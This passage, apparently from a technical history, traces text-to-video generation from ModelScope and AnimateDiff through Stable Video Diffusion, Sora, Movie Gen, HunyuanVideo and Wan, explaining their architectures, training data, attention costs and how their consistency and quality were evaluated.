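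*FETV* used ModelScope to make two-second clips of 256×256 pixels at 8 frames a second, which took about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. Wang and colleagues report an FVD of 550, which can't be compared with Video LDM's similar score because the two were measured on different collections of videos.

In March 2023, the Reddit user chaindrop gave ModelScope the prompt "Will Smith eating spaghetti" and posted the result. VICE wrote that the actor looked more like his fish character in *Shark Tale* than like himself, and that he scooped noodles into his mouth or bit them out of his hands. Futurism's *Nightmare Fuel* describes a "quickly morphing Smith" and treats the clip as typical of AI video at the time. The clip went viral, and people have since used the same prompt as an informal test of new models.

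The 19-second clip consisted of ten two-second segments that were generated separately with ModelScope and then joined, according to Mezha.Media's retelling of an Ars Technica report. Nothing in the system connected Smith's face in one segment with his face in the next. His face also morphed within segments, which is more telling than the changes between them. The clip spread as a joke because it was grotesque, so it is poor evidence of average quality, but it shows what someone outside a laboratory could make eleven months after the first video diffusion paper. Under a generous definition of "coherent", it met the first threshold, a coherent low-resolution clip of a second or two.

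Open weights also allowed others to train ModelScope further. *FETV* describes one offshoot, ZeroScope, whose makers did this with only 9,923 clips and 29,769 single frames. ZeroScope made three-second clips at 576×320, without the stock-footage watermark that models trained on WebVid tend to reproduce.

### One motion module for many image models

Hobbyists had meanwhile trained many variants of Stable Diffusion, each specialised in a style, such as anime or ink painting, or in a particular subject. These variants produced only still images, and few of their makers could afford to train a video model. *Align your Latents* had suggested that existing temporal layers could be inserted into such variants to animate them. With image layers tuned on 11 photographs of a cat and temporal layers that had never processed those photographs, its model generated a video of the same cat walking.

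Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed *AnimateDiff* to reuse learned motion across image models. They trained and released a single motion module that anyone could insert into variants of the same Stable Diffusion version without further training.

They also dealt with the loss of image quality that Video LDM had accepted. WebVid's frames contain motion blur, compression damage and watermarks, and a motion module trained on them directly may learn those along with the movement. Guo and colleagues therefore began with a small add-on, the domain adapter, and trained it on single WebVid frames. If $W$ is one of the frozen weight matrices in an attention layer and $z$ its input, the layer computes

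$$Wz + \alpha\,AB^{T}z$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two narrow matrices that hold everything the adapter learns. (This $\alpha$ is a setting that people choose, unlike the learned weight in Video LDM.) With $\alpha = 1$, the image model draws frames that look like WebVid. The motion module then trains on video with the adapter in place, so it has less reason to learn the look of the footage. For generation, the user sets $\alpha$ to 0 and the adapter disappears. Guo and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between these values and found that the watermark faded as it fell.

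The module applies attention across time, separately at each position in the picture. It needs a code for each frame's place in the sequence because attention by itself ignores order. Guo and colleagues also tried a module of about the same size that used convolution instead, but it made all the frames identical.

In a user study, participants ranked AnimateDiff against two other ways of animating a personalised model, with 3 as the best possible average. AnimateDiff scored 2.83 for smoothness, while the others scored 1.62 and 1.56. It scored 2.28 for preserving the personal style, below the 2.62 for Text2Video-Zero, which involves no video training.

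Users could also train the module to produce a new camera movement, such as a zoom. About 50 example clips and one to two hours of training were enough, and the result took up about 30 megabytes. With only five clips, quality fell sharply, apparently because the module learned the clips' textures instead of their shared movement.

### Choosing what to train on

In *Stable Video Diffusion* (November 2023), Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues at Stability AI reused the architecture of Video LDM and focused mainly on the training data rather than the new layers.

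Stable Video Diffusion built its training set from a large collection of long videos. A model trained on clips with undetected cuts learns to switch scenes abruptly, so the paper used a cut detector at three frame rates to catch slow fades as well as hard cuts. This produced about four times as many clips as there were before cut detection, for a total of 577 million clips averaging under 12 seconds, or 212 years of video.

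Every clip then got three captions. One program described the middle frame, another described the clip as a whole, and a language model combined the two descriptions. Blattmann and colleagues compared models trained on each kind and were surprised that the one trained on middle-frame captions performed best, since those captions can't describe movement. They used middle-frame captions half of the time and each of the other kinds a quarter of the time.

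Many of the clips were unsuitable. Some barely moved, and others were ugly, covered in text or badly captioned. To decide how many to discard, Blattmann and colleagues took a random 9.8 million clips and removed the worst 12.5%, 25% or 50% by one measure at a time. They trained the same small model on each remainder and asked people to compare the results on 64 prompts. This led to four filters:

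- the 25% with the least movement, which software estimated by tracking how pixels shift between frames
- the 25% with the lowest score for visual appeal
- the 25% with the most written text
- the 50% whose captions matched the picture least well.

The filters overlap, and 152 million clips, about 26%, remained. The case for the movement filter was weaker than for the others. When Blattmann and colleagues combined the votes on quality and on prompt following, the unfiltered set ranked first, but they applied the filter anyway because they considered quality more important.

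People preferred the model trained on the 2.3 million clips left after filtering the small sample over one trained on all 9.8 million, both for quality and for how well it followed the prompt. They also preferred it over a model trained on about 10 million clips from WebVid and one trained on about 10 million from InternVid, another public collection. When the filtered and unfiltered sets each had 50 million clips, people again preferred the model trained on filtered clips, and they still did after both models had trained further on 250,000 high-quality clips.

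The text of the paper gives the winners of these comparisons but not the margins. Each question in a comparison received about 190 votes (64 prompts with about three votes each), so a lead of less than about 14 percentage points (57% to 43%) could be chance. The results went in the same direction in every test of the complete set of filters, which is better evidence than any single result.

The base model trained on the filtered clips reached an FVD of 242 on UCF-101, less than half the 551 of Video LDM, which had nearly the same architecture. The improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone, because Blattmann and colleagues also had far more video, trained every layer instead of freezing those from the image model, and added more noise when training at higher resolutions.

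The best-known versions of Stable Video Diffusion start from a still picture and continue it for 14 or 25 frames at 1024×576. To compare the longer version with commercial services, Blattmann and colleagues interpolated frames to stretch its clips to 3.9 seconds. Raters preferred the visual quality of these clips to that of clips from Runway's Gen-2 and from a Pika Labs model used through the chat service Discord. At the time, Gen-2's website returned four-second clips at 1408×768, roughly a second short of the threshold of about five seconds in high definition. Stable Video Diffusion's weights were free to download, but its resolution was below high definition.

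### Why motion stayed small and identity slipped

Blattmann and colleagues list too little motion as one of their model's faults, even though they had discarded the most static clips. None of these papers tests the cause directly, but their designs and secondary results suggest an explanation.

A temporal layer has to make separately generated frames consistent, and the simplest way to do that is to make them alike. The convolutional version of AnimateDiff's motion module made them identical, producing a still picture. Training data with many nearly motionless clips also pushes models toward less motion.

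Large movements are also harder to keep consistent, because temporal attention compares only the same position in different frames. On Video LDM's finest grid, each position covers 8×8 pixels, so a face that moves a quarter of the way across a 512-pixel frame ends up 16 positions away. As in the 3D U-Net of 2022, the coarser grids and the spatial layers help connect the face's old and new positions. But Video LDM and AnimateDiff freeze their spatial layers, which were trained on single images and not on matching content between frames.

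ModelScope was an exception in the amount of motion it produced. Wang and colleagues, who trained it on frames a third of a second apart, found that its clips moved more than Make-A-Video's. A great deal can change between frames that far apart, and Smith's face changed along with everything else.

Identity is hard to maintain because the prompt barely specifies it. "A man eating" fits any number of faces, and every frame gets the same prompt, so only the temporal layers can keep the face consistent. If they are slightly off, two key frames half a second apart show slightly different men. The interpolation model then fills the gap with a gradual transition, so the motion looks smooth but features such as the man's nose change shape.

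The cat example supports this reading, because once the image layers had learned one particular cat, its appearance no longer depended on the temporal layers alone. The cat stayed recognisable, at least in the published samples. Stable Video Diffusion gets a similar benefit by feeding a copy of its starting picture into the network with every frame. Even then, weak guidance could let the video depart from the picture, while strong guidance made the colours too intense, so Blattmann and colleagues started with weak guidance and increased it from the first frame to the last.

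These models kept video consistent for only a few seconds, because their temporal layers learned to connect only the frames of one short clip. *Align your Latents* tested its text-to-video model on longer sequences, with each frame attending only to frames at most eight away. This produced videos of up to 30 seconds, but the quality declined, and the paper describes the method as fragile.

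## Sora, February 2024

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI showed a few dozen clips from a text-to-video model called Sora. The announcement, *Creating video from text*, gives the maximum length as one minute. Three months earlier, Stable Video Diffusion made 25 frames at a time, and Runway's Gen-2 website returned four-second clips.

*Sora Generates Videos with Stunning Geometrical Consistency* (2024) compares Sora with the older systems Gen-2 and Pika by using software to rebuild a three-dimensional scene from each video, which works best when objects keep their shape as the camera moves. The test used published Sora clips of six scenes, and Gen-2 and Pika generated their own versions from the first frames and prompts of those clips. The scenes rebuilt from Sora's videos were much clearer. The paper attributes this to both better consistency and longer clips, which show each object from more angles,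 so the result doesn't measure consistency alone. The comparison also favoured Sora because OpenAI had chosen the Sora clips and the other two models had to continue from Sora's frames.

### From video to patches

OpenAI published Sora's method only in outline. An early outside review, *Sora* (2024), had to rely partly on reverse engineering.

Sora's autoencoder first compresses the video in both space and time, as Phenaki's encoder did in 2022. Sora then cuts the compressed video into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover some area and some span of time. Each patch becomes one token for a transformer. Since a still image is a video with one frame, the same network can train on both pictures and clips.

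Earlier systems usually trimmed and cropped their training videos to one standard size, such as four seconds at 256×256 pixels. OpenAI trained Sora on videos at their original lengths and shapes. Sora generates a clip from patches of noise arranged in a grid of the desired size, so it can produce a wide 1920×1080 frame, a vertical one or anything between. In OpenAI's comparison, a version trained on square crops sometimes left the subject partly outside the frame.

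OpenAI didn't test what the longer training clips contributed. They probably helped with consistency, because a four-second clip rarely shows someone leave the picture and come back.

### The diffusion transformer

Sora's denoising network is a diffusion transformer, a design that Peebles and Xie developed for still images in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022). They wanted to know whether a standard transformer could replace the U-Net in diffusion models. Peebles later co-wrote OpenAI's report.

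Their system compresses a 256×256 picture into a 32×32 grid and cuts the grid into squares with sides of $p$ positions. The number of tokens is

$$T = \left(\frac{32}{p}\right)^2$$

which gives 16 tokens for $p=8$, 64 for $p=4$ and 256 for $p=2$. Each token also carries a code for its place in the picture. The tokens pass through a stack of identical blocks, 28 in the largest model. In each block, attention lets every token draw on all the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. The denoising step and the requested category, such as a breed of dog, control how the block scales and shifts the tokens' values. A final layer turns each token into an estimate of the noise in its square.

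The largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on a standard set of labelled photographs, compared with 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model, a latent U-Net that needed about the same computation per step.

Peebles and Xie also trained twelve models, combining four network sizes with the three patch sizes. Models that used more computation per step made better pictures. Larger networks helped, as did smaller patches, which increase the number of tokens but barely change the number of parameters. Running a smaller model for more denoising steps worked less well than using a larger one. With 1,000 steps, the second-largest network used 80.7 trillion operations per picture and had an FID of 25.9. With 128 steps, the largest used 15.2 trillion and had a better FID of 23.7.

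These experiments gave developers a fairly predictable way to improve quality by using more computation, though none involved video. According to *Generative Models* (2026), diffusion transformers have since become a dominant family of generative models.

### How attention can carry a jacket past a pillar

Suppose a man in a green jacket walks behind a pillar on the left in frame 10 and comes out on the right in frame 60. With factorised attention, the jacket's tokens in frame 60 can attend only to the rest of that frame and to the same position in other frames. They can't attend directly to the jacket in frame 10, because that position shows only a wall there.

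The colour of the jacket can still get there as it does in the 3D U-Net, through a temporal layer and then a spatial one. But the token in the middle represents a piece of pillar or wall, and it also has to carry information about the jacket. *CogVideoX* (Yang, Teng et al., 2024) describes the same problem for a head that moves between neighbouring frames, and argues that such indirect routes are harder to learn and make large movements harder to keep consistent.

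With full spacetime attention, the jacket's tokens in frame 60 can attend directly to those in frame 10. Information about the jacket doesn't have to pass through the frames in which the pillar hides the man, so the length of the occlusion matters less. The network denoises both views of the jacket together, so it can make them the same green.

However, both frames must be in the same clip, and Phenaki, for example, worked from only the last 0.6 seconds. OpenAI emphasises this requirement and attributes Sora's consistency to "foresight of many frames at a time".

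Full attention became practical largely through compression. If the encoder compresses each frame separately, full attention over a five-second high-definition clip takes about 3 trillion comparisons per layer. CogVideoX's encoder also merges every four frames into one. If each token then covers a 2×2 square of the compressed grid, 108,000 tokens remain and full attention takes about 12 billion comparisons, fewer than the 25 billion that factorised attention would need without the extra compression. A one-minute clip compressed the same way would still take about 1.7 trillion.

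OpenAI's report doesn't specify whether Sora uses full attention or separate spatial and temporal attention, and a diffusion transformer can use either. *Enhance-A-Video* (2025) lists Open-Sora, an open model, among the models that separate the two, and CogVideoX among those with full attention. The best evidence on how full attention behaves therefore comes from models whose internals outsiders can inspect.

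Yang and colleagues report that full attention gave better results in CogVideoX. *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) finds that some layers of the same model do much more than others to match points between frames. Extra guidance through the three strongest layers raised a subject-consistency score from 0.916 to 0.928, while guidance through the three weakest lowered it slightly. The gain is small, but it suggests that this matching helps cause the consistency. *Sparse VideoGen* (2025) finds that many parts of full attention specialise. Some attend mostly to nearby tokens and others to the same position across frames, much as factorised attention does by design. The advantage of full attention may therefore come from a fairly small share of its comparisons.

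### Captions written by machine

Most online videos have short or inaccurate descriptions. OpenAI trained a model to write highly detailed captions and used it to caption every video in Sora's training set. OpenAI reports that the detailed captions improved overall video quality and how closely the videos followed the text. When someone enters a short prompt, a GPT language model expands it into a long one in the style of those captions.

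Detailed captions may also have helped keep a person's appearance consistent, since a paragraph describing a man's beard, glasses and coat leaves fewer details unspecified. OpenAI didn't test this separately.

Yang and colleagues published a captioning method of this kind with their video model, CogVideoX. One model writes a short caption for the whole clip, another describes individual frames in detail, and GPT-4 combines the frame descriptions into a summary. They then trained a smaller language model on GPT-4's summaries so that they could process millions of clips. CogVideoX has open weights and makes clips of up to ten seconds at 1360×768, so during 2024 anyone with the hardware could reach the second threshold, about five seconds in high definition.

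### The same prompt with 32 times the compute

To show the effect of scale, OpenAI generated clips from the same prompt and starting noise after training with a base amount of computation, 4 times that amount and 32 times that amount. The clips improved markedly as training computation increased.

The comparison shows that more training computation produced a better clip for at least one prompt. This fits the results of Peebles and Xie, who had also published images generated from the same noise by models of increasing size, but who reported an FID score for every model as well. OpenAI published no scores, so readers can't tell how typical the example was, how quickly quality rose, or whether the gains were slowing.

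OpenAI also left out the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation in the base run. The run with 32 times as much computation may have processed far more video, in which case data and computation increased together. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) later named the types of data (public datasets, web crawls, licensed footage and material made in-house) but not the quantities. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training Sora Turbo, the version released in December, took between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, a hundredfold range that is wider than the 32-fold range in OpenAI's comparison.

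OpenAI nevertheless described Sora's three-dimensional consistency and its ability to track hidden objects as "purely phenomena of scale". Testing that would require measuring these abilities in models that differ only in scale. Some outside experts had a similar impression. Jeong Joon Park, who works on generating three-dimensional scenes at the University of Michigan, said in Scientific American's *Everything to Know about OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* that OpenAI had "just scaled it up" from almost identical existing methods. Park had no access to the details either.

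### What the preview clips got wrong

OpenAI published five clips as examples of Sora's weaknesses:

- A person runs in a physically implausible way.
- Wolf pups appear from nowhere while a group of them is playing.
- A basketball goes through a hoop and changes shape unnaturally.
- Archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that doesn't behave like a rigid object.
- A grandmother blows at the candles on her cake, an example of the trouble Sora had with interactions between people and objects.

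OpenAI also acknowledged that glass didn't shatter properly, that a bitten cookie might show no bite mark and that long clips could become incoherent. These faults mainly concern persistence and physics. OpenAI did not list flicker, the most obvious problem of the early models.

Outsiders found more errors in the clips that OpenAI had presented as successes. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, pointed out the next day that in one clip a man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt and disappears. In another, which shows two pirate ships fighting inside a cup of coffee, the rim of the cup leaves the picture and then, according to *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, comes back up out of the waves. OpenAI's announcement said it had solved the problem of keeping a subject the same while it is out of view, but the technical report from the same day said that Sora managed this "often,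 though not always".

The best-known clip shows a woman walking through Tokyo at night. Scientific American noticed that when the clip cuts to a close-up, a blotchy pattern appears on her dress and her jacket is longer. Her necklace is missing in some shots. OpenAI claimed that Sora could keep a character's appearance across several shots in one clip, which makes February 2024 a candidate for when the fifth threshold was first met, though this clip fails it by a strict standard.

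### Selected clips and ordinary ones

OpenAI wrote that Sora had generated every clip in the announcement "without modification". That rules out editing, but OpenAI could still have picked the best clips, and a viewer cannot tell how many attempts it discarded.

By December, more than 300 early users had made over 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI. Shy Kids, a production company in Toronto, used Sora for *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. In fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), Patrick Cederberg of Shy Kids estimated that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used. He also spoke of "hundreds" of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds. The two figures don't quite match, because the film contains about 90 seconds of footage and a ratio of 300 to 1 would require at least 1,350 clips. Even the lower figure means that most clips went unused,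 though film-makers also discard plenty of good footage from a camera.

Sora kept objects fairly consistent within a shot, but carried nothing over from one generation to the next. Shy Kids described the balloon and the clothes in great detail in every prompt, but the balloon still came out in the wrong colour or with a face on it. They fixed such errors by hand. They also worked at 480p to save time and enlarged the result with other software. Each clip took 10 to 20 minutes to generate. They could choose lengths of up to a minute, so at least a few people outside OpenAI had access to that limit.

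The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee also tested Sora early, posting clips from three prompts two weeks after the announcement. He observed that the legs of walking figures often cross and merge (PetaPixel, *Marques Brownlee Tries Out OpenAI’s Video Generator Sora and Shares His Thoughts*, 2024).

### What users received in December

OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024, almost ten months after the preview. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes the released model, Sora Turbo, as significantly faster than the February version. The maximum length was 20 seconds, a third of what OpenAI had announced, and the maximum resolution was 1080p. The product was not available at launch in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, and OpenAI closed it in April 2026.

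Most subscribers could not make videos at the maximum length and resolution. The $20 Plus plan stopped at five seconds and 720p, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its Sora video generator generally available* (2024). Only the $200 Pro plan offered 20 seconds and 1080p. *OpenAI reveals new video generator Sora Turbo* (2024) gives the Pro allowance as 10,000 credits for up to 500 priority videos, but reaching 500 meant making only the cheapest 480p clips, at 20 credits each. A 1080p clip cost 100 to 2,000 credits, so the allowance covered 5 to 100 of them. Pro subscribers could also make unlimited videos in a slower queue.

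Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Sora doesn't feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be* reported that high demand led OpenAI to stop accepting new accounts within hours. Competitors such as Runway's Gen-3 Alpha and Kuaishou's Kling had come out during the wait for Sora, and Digital Trends considered many of their clips better.

Early reviews describe familiar faults. Brownlee, who tested the release version before launch, found that objects disappeared and reappeared for no reason, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora is launching today* (2024). The front and back legs of walking animals swapped places. Digital Camera World's *Horrifying yet hilarious viral gymnastics video* describes a clip in which a gymnast's limbs distort and her head appears to come off in mid-air.

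Viral clips of failures are as selectively chosen as a company's showcase, since people share the funniest ones. In *Sora*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted the result of the first prompt he tried, a pelican riding a bicycle along the coast. Halfway through, the pelican morphs to face the other way and cycles back. He didn't pick the clip for being good or bad, but one clip can't establish a failure rate.

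Sora Turbo may have given up some quality for speed, and OpenAI published no comparison with the February model. A loss of quality can't fully explain the disappointing reviews, because in February Brownlee had already noticed the trouble with legs and Marcus had seen a man vanish in a video.

By the time of this release at the latest, ordinary subscribers could generate five seconds of high-definition video. The release did not let them generate a full minute, which OpenAI had first shown in February.

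## Movie Gen, HunyuanVideo and Wan: published recipes, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI kept much of Sora's design private. In October 2024, Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) described a similar system in far more detail, including network sizes, the training schedule and tests of individual design choices. Meta's largest video model has 30 billion parameters and generates 256 frames at a time, which last 16 seconds at 16 frames a second or 10.7 seconds at 24. Tencent published *HunyuanVideo* (2024) in December and Alibaba published *Wan* (2025) in early 2025, and both companies released their models' weights.

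All three models are transformers with full spacetime attention, and much of the recipe serves to make that affordable.

### Compressing time as well as space

Movie Gen's video autoencoder shrinks a clip by a factor of 8 in height, width and time. Meta built it by adding layers that work across time to an image autoencoder, much as earlier groups had extended image diffusion models. The encoder turns 256 frames of 768×768 pixels into a block of 32×96×96 positions, with 16 numbers at each. This reduces 453 million numbers to 4.7 million, a factor of 96.

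Video is easier to compress in time than in height and width. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) describes experiments by HPC-AI Tech, a company that trained a low-cost open model. Doubling the compression in height and width required four times as many numbers per position to keep the same quality, while adding fourfold compression in time required no more numbers.

Each compressed frame in Movie Gen represents eight real ones, so the system needs no separate interpolation model. But this compression made Meta's autoencoder slightly less accurate at reproducing video than one that handles each frame separately (32.3 against 34.1 decibels, where higher is better), and it smoothed out fine texture in fast-moving scenes.

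The first version also produced visible spots because the encoder stored extreme values at a few positions, perhaps as a shortcut for keeping information about the whole picture. Meta's team removed the spots by adding a penalty for values far from the average.

### Counting tokens and comparisons

The transformer groups the positions in each compressed frame into 2×2 squares, and each square becomes one token:

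$$\frac{256}{8}\times\frac{768}{8\times 2}\times\frac{768}{8\times 2}=32\times 48\times 48=73{,}728$$

A token therefore covers 16×16 pixels over eight frames. Full attention needs $73{,}728^2$, or about 5.4 billion, comparisons in each attention layer.

With factorised attention, the 2,304 tokens in each of the 32 compressed frames would attend to one another, and each position would separately attend to itself across time:

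$$32\times 2{,}304^2+2{,}304\times 32^2\approx 172\text{ million}$$

Full attention thus makes about 32 times as many comparisons. Without compression in time, the clip would have 589,824 tokens and full attention would make 348 billion comparisons, 64 times as many as with compression.

Attention isn't the only cost. *Wan* gives the main computation in a transformer of $L$ layers as

$$L\,(\alpha b s h^2+\beta b s^2 h)$$

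where $s$ is the number of tokens in a clip, $b$ the number of clips processed together, $h$ the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The first term covers the layers that process each token separately, and the second covers attention. Only the second grows with the square of the number of tokens, so at a million tokens attention can take up 95% of the training time.

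Meta and Alibaba published no test of whether full attention is worth the extra computation. Tencent's team says that it performs better than factorised attention, but cites other groups' work as support. ByteDance's *Seaweed-7B* (2025), a report on a smaller model, compared full attention with a design that needs less computation because every other layer attends only within frames. With enough training computation, full attention reached a lower loss, but human raters saw only a marginal improvement in videos made from text. They saw a clearer benefit in videos that start from a given picture, where motion was more consistent and natural. The report gives no figures for these ratings.

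HPC-AI Tech tried to reduce the token count with an experimental autoencoder that shrinks height and width each by a factor of 32. This cuts a five-second clip from 76,000 tokens to 19,000 and makes generation more than ten times faster. The resulting videos were blurrier, though the team also ran out of computing resources before training finished.

### Flow matching

Movie Gen uses flow matching, a variant of diffusion in which the network learns how to move from noise towards a clip. The notation reverses the earlier numbering: $X_0$ is now the noise and $X_1$ the clean compressed clip. Training mixes them in a straight line:

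$$X_t=t\,X_1+\bigl(1-(1-\sigma_{\min})\,t\bigr)X_0$$

Here $t$ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the clip. The constant $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.00001, small enough to ignore. The direction and speed of travel along this line, called the velocity, is

$$V_t=X_1-(1-\sigma_{\min})X_0$$

or, in effect, the clip minus the noise. The network $u$ receives the mixture, the time $t$ and the encoded prompt $P$, and training minimises the squared error of its estimate:

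$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(X_t,P,t;\theta)-V_t\rVert^2$$

To generate a video, the program starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the estimated direction:

$$X_{t+\Delta t}=X_t+\Delta t\;u(X_t,P,t;\theta)$$

Although a straight line connects each noise sample to its clip in training, the path during generation usually bends. As in ordinary diffusion, the network estimates an average over the possible clips, and that average changes as the scene takes shape.

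In Meta's comparison, raters preferred flow matching to diffusion by 16.5 points for overall quality and 7.1 for following the prompt. These are net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The test used a 5-billion-parameter model, clips of 352×192 pixels and 381 prompts. One advantage of flow matching is that training includes pure noise, the state from which generation starts, whereas standard diffusion schedules leave a faint trace of the clip even at their noisiest step. That advantage can't explain Meta's result, because the diffusion model it tested used a schedule corrected to end in pure noise.

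The first steps of generation largely determine the scene and its motion, so Movie Gen takes half of its 50 steps in the first tenth of the path from noise to clip, then takes increasingly large steps. The quality is close to that of 250 equal steps.

### From still images to 16-second clips

Meta's team trained the model in three stages, starting with images:

| Stage | Samples processed | Tokens in an image or 256-frame clip | H100 processors |
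|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion images | 256 | 1,536 |
| Images and video, 256 pixels | 395 million clips | 8,192 | 3,072, then 6,144 |
| Images and video, 768 pixels | 74 million clips | 73,728 | 6,144, then 4,096 |

The last stage processed the fewest clips but used most of the computation. Compared with starting on images alone, training on images and video together from the beginning made both the pictures and their consistency over time significantly worse for the same number of processor hours.

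The training set contained roughly 100 million clips and a billion images, so the model processed many clips several times. Software cut longer videos at scene changes into single shots of 4 to 16 seconds. It first removed small, ugly or text-covered footage, then clips that were static, shaky or resembled slideshows, and finally near-duplicates. The team sampled common subjects less often so they wouldn't dominate. Because every clip was a single shot, the model had little chance to learn how a character should look after a cut.

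Meta captioned Movie Gen's training clips with a language model that can process video, producing captions that averaged 100 words. Compared with captions that a language model had assembled from descriptions of three frames, these improved how well generated clips followed the prompt by a net 10.8 points, mostly because the motion matched better, but did not change overall quality. For Stable Video Diffusion, by contrast, captions of a single frame had worked best.

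Meta also had raters compare successive versions of the model during the 768-pixel stage. In the first comparison, raters preferred the later version on consistency by 9 points. In the next three, they preferred the earlier version by 0.7, 4.3 and 1.3 points, but these differences are small enough to be mostly chance. Overall quality kept improving or stayed level, so further training at this stage seems to have improved other qualities more than consistency.

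Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on a small set of clips. People had chosen these clips for their lighting, colour and movement, and had corrected the captions. The team trained several versions with different data and settings and averaged their parameters. Raters preferred the result to the model before fine-tuning by 34.7 points overall, by 18.4 points for the amount of motion and by 8.1 for consistency.

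ByteDance fine-tuned Seaweed-7B on 700,000 selected videos, which made its output more attractive but often damaged motion and the structure of objects. To repair this, ByteDance had annotators pick the best and worst of four generated videos for each prompt, then trained the model to favour the best over the worst.

### Upscaling without new flicker

A separate 7-billion-parameter model enlarges Movie Gen's clips to 1080p. It encodes each frame separately to keep the picture sharp, but a transformer then processes a window of 14 frames together. Memory limits prevented training on longer windows.

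Enlarging each window independently caused visible jumps at the boundaries, because the model generated different detail in neighbouring windows. Meta overlapped the windows and averaged their shared compressed frames at every denoising step, so each window influenced the next while the detail was still forming. The method needs no extra training.

### How raters judged Movie Gen

Meta wrote 1,003 prompts and asked people to compare Movie Gen's clips with those of other systems. These are its net win rates, in percentage points:

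| Rival | Overall quality | Consistency | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma | 60.6 | 42.1 | 23.6 |
| Runway Gen-3 | 35.0 | 33.1 | −1.7 |
| Sora | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Kling 1.5 | 3.9 | 13.5 | −10.0 |

The standard deviation for overall quality was about 5 points, so Movie Gen was roughly level with Kling and its lead over Sora was modest. Kling's clips had more motion but were less consistent, and the test counted motion even when it was distorted.

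Meta could compare Movie Gen with Sora only on clips that OpenAI had published, so the team picked one of five Movie Gen clips for each prompt to make the comparison fairer. It did not hand-pick clips for either side when comparing Movie Gen with the other three models.

Meta also trained a version that puts a person from a photo into a video. At first the photos came from the training clips themselves, and the model learned to copy the expression and head position along with the face. The team then added photos from other videos and artificial ones. Raters preferred the new version's motion by a net 26 points, but the share of clips in which even the worst frame looked at least somewhat like the person fell from 87% to 66%. After fine-tuning, that share was 60%. Raters still judged the face at least somewhat consistent from frame to frame in 96% of clips, so a face could stay consistent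 without resembling the person in the photo.

### What HunyuanVideo and Wan changed

HunyuanVideo has 13 billion parameters and generates 129 frames at 1280×720, a little over five seconds of video. Its autoencoder compresses time by a factor of 4, compared with 8 for Movie Gen. With 2×2 patches, a clip is 118,800 tokens, more than Movie Gen needs for twice as many (somewhat smaller) frames. Tencent's team trained the autoencoder from scratch on images and video instead of starting from an image autoencoder. They also skipped frames at random during training to help it handle fast movement.

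The HunyuanVideo team chose the size of its model by first training a series of smaller ones, with 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters. For video, the results suggest that with ten times the computation, it is best to make the model about 2.3 times larger and use about 4.3 times as much data. The experiments covered only low-resolution training and measured loss, not consistency.

Sixty professional evaluators compared HunyuanVideo with five commercial models on 1,533 prompts, with each model given one attempt per prompt. HunyuanVideo had the highest overall satisfaction rate, at 41.3%, compared with 37.7% for the best of three unnamed Chinese models, 27.4% for Runway's Gen-3 and 24.8% for Luma 1.6. HunyuanVideo also ranked first for motion quality. The test did not include Sora.

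Wan comes in two sizes, with 14 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger one typically handles 81 frames at 1280×720, or 75,600 tokens. Alibaba's main change was a small autoencoder, with 127 million parameters, that decodes video 2.5 times as fast as HunyuanVideo's.

Long clips can also become inconsistent where separately processed pieces meet. Movie Gen's decoder works through a clip in overlapping pieces and blends the overlaps. HunyuanVideo does something similar, which left visible faults until Tencent's team used the same procedure in training. Wan's autoencoder, like Phenaki's encoder, never uses later frames to process earlier ones. It handles up to four frames at a time and keeps its intermediate results for the last few, so the next piece continues directly from them. Memory use therefore doesn't grow with the length of the video.

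Alibaba's tests of individual design choices provide little evidence about temporal consistency because they all use the small model to generate still images. The tests compare text encoders, autoencoder losses and ways of sharing parameters.

The human comparison is also hard to interpret. According to a note, raters preferred Wan 44% to 49% of the time against three unnamed Chinese models and 68% of the time against Runway. But the same numbers are labeled a "win rate gap" in the heading, which would mean a far larger lead.

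Alibaba also scored how similar the subject looks from frame to frame. Wan's larger model scored 0.946, HunyuanVideo 0.935, and Sora 0.925, which was the lowest score among seven models. But Sora also scored highest for large movements, and a subject that moves a lot naturally looks less similar across frames. These small differences therefore don't establish that Wan was better at preserving identity.

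### How long open weights took to catch up with Sora

Open models were still well behind Sora for most of 2024. In December, *HunyuanVideo* described the performance of earlier open models, including Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora, as far behind Sora's.

HunyuanVideo arrived about ten months after Sora's February 2024 preview. On VBench, an automatic benchmark that combines 16 measures of video quality and prompt following, it scored 83.2% against Sora's 84.3%. Wan's larger model scored 86.2%, in an entry dated 24 February 2025. Open-weight models with comparable short-clip quality therefore appeared ten months to a year after Sora was first shown.

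HunyuanVideo hardly lagged behind Sora, measured from when the public could use each model. OpenAI opened Sora to subscribers in the same month that Tencent published HunyuanVideo, and Sora's cheaper subscription offered clips of about the same length and resolution as HunyuanVideo's. Wan's small model needs only 8.2 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have, but it generates video at 480p.

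Sora's clip length took longer to match than its quality. *Open-Sora* (2024), a project that reproduced key techniques from OpenAI's report, reached 16 seconds at up to 720p by December 2024, but its VBench score was 4.5 points below Sora's. HunyuanVideo and Wan came close to Sora's quality only for clips of about five seconds. None of these models matched the minute-long video that OpenAI had shown in February 2024.

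### What the low training costs leave out

Two reports from 2025 suggest that a competitive model need not be very expensive to train. This table compares their models with the three larger efforts:

| Model | Parameters | Training video | Reported hardware or time |
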